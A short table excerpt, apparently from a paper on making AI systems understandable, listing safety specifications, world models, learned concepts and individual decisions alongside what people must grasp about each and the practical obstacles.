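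| Safety specification | People must be able to apply it to any outcome and notice what it omits | One-sentence specifications are readable, but people find what-if questions hard even with ten rules |
| World model | Experts must understand each part, its limits and what is missing | The equations for ACAS X are short; learned models of video games run to thousands of lines, and nobody has tested an expert audit of one |
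| Concepts that a neural network detects | People must know what each concept responds to | Systems trained only on final answers often learn the wrong concepts |
| A single decision | The person affected must understand the reason | Short explanations are often possible, but they need not reveal flaws in the model |
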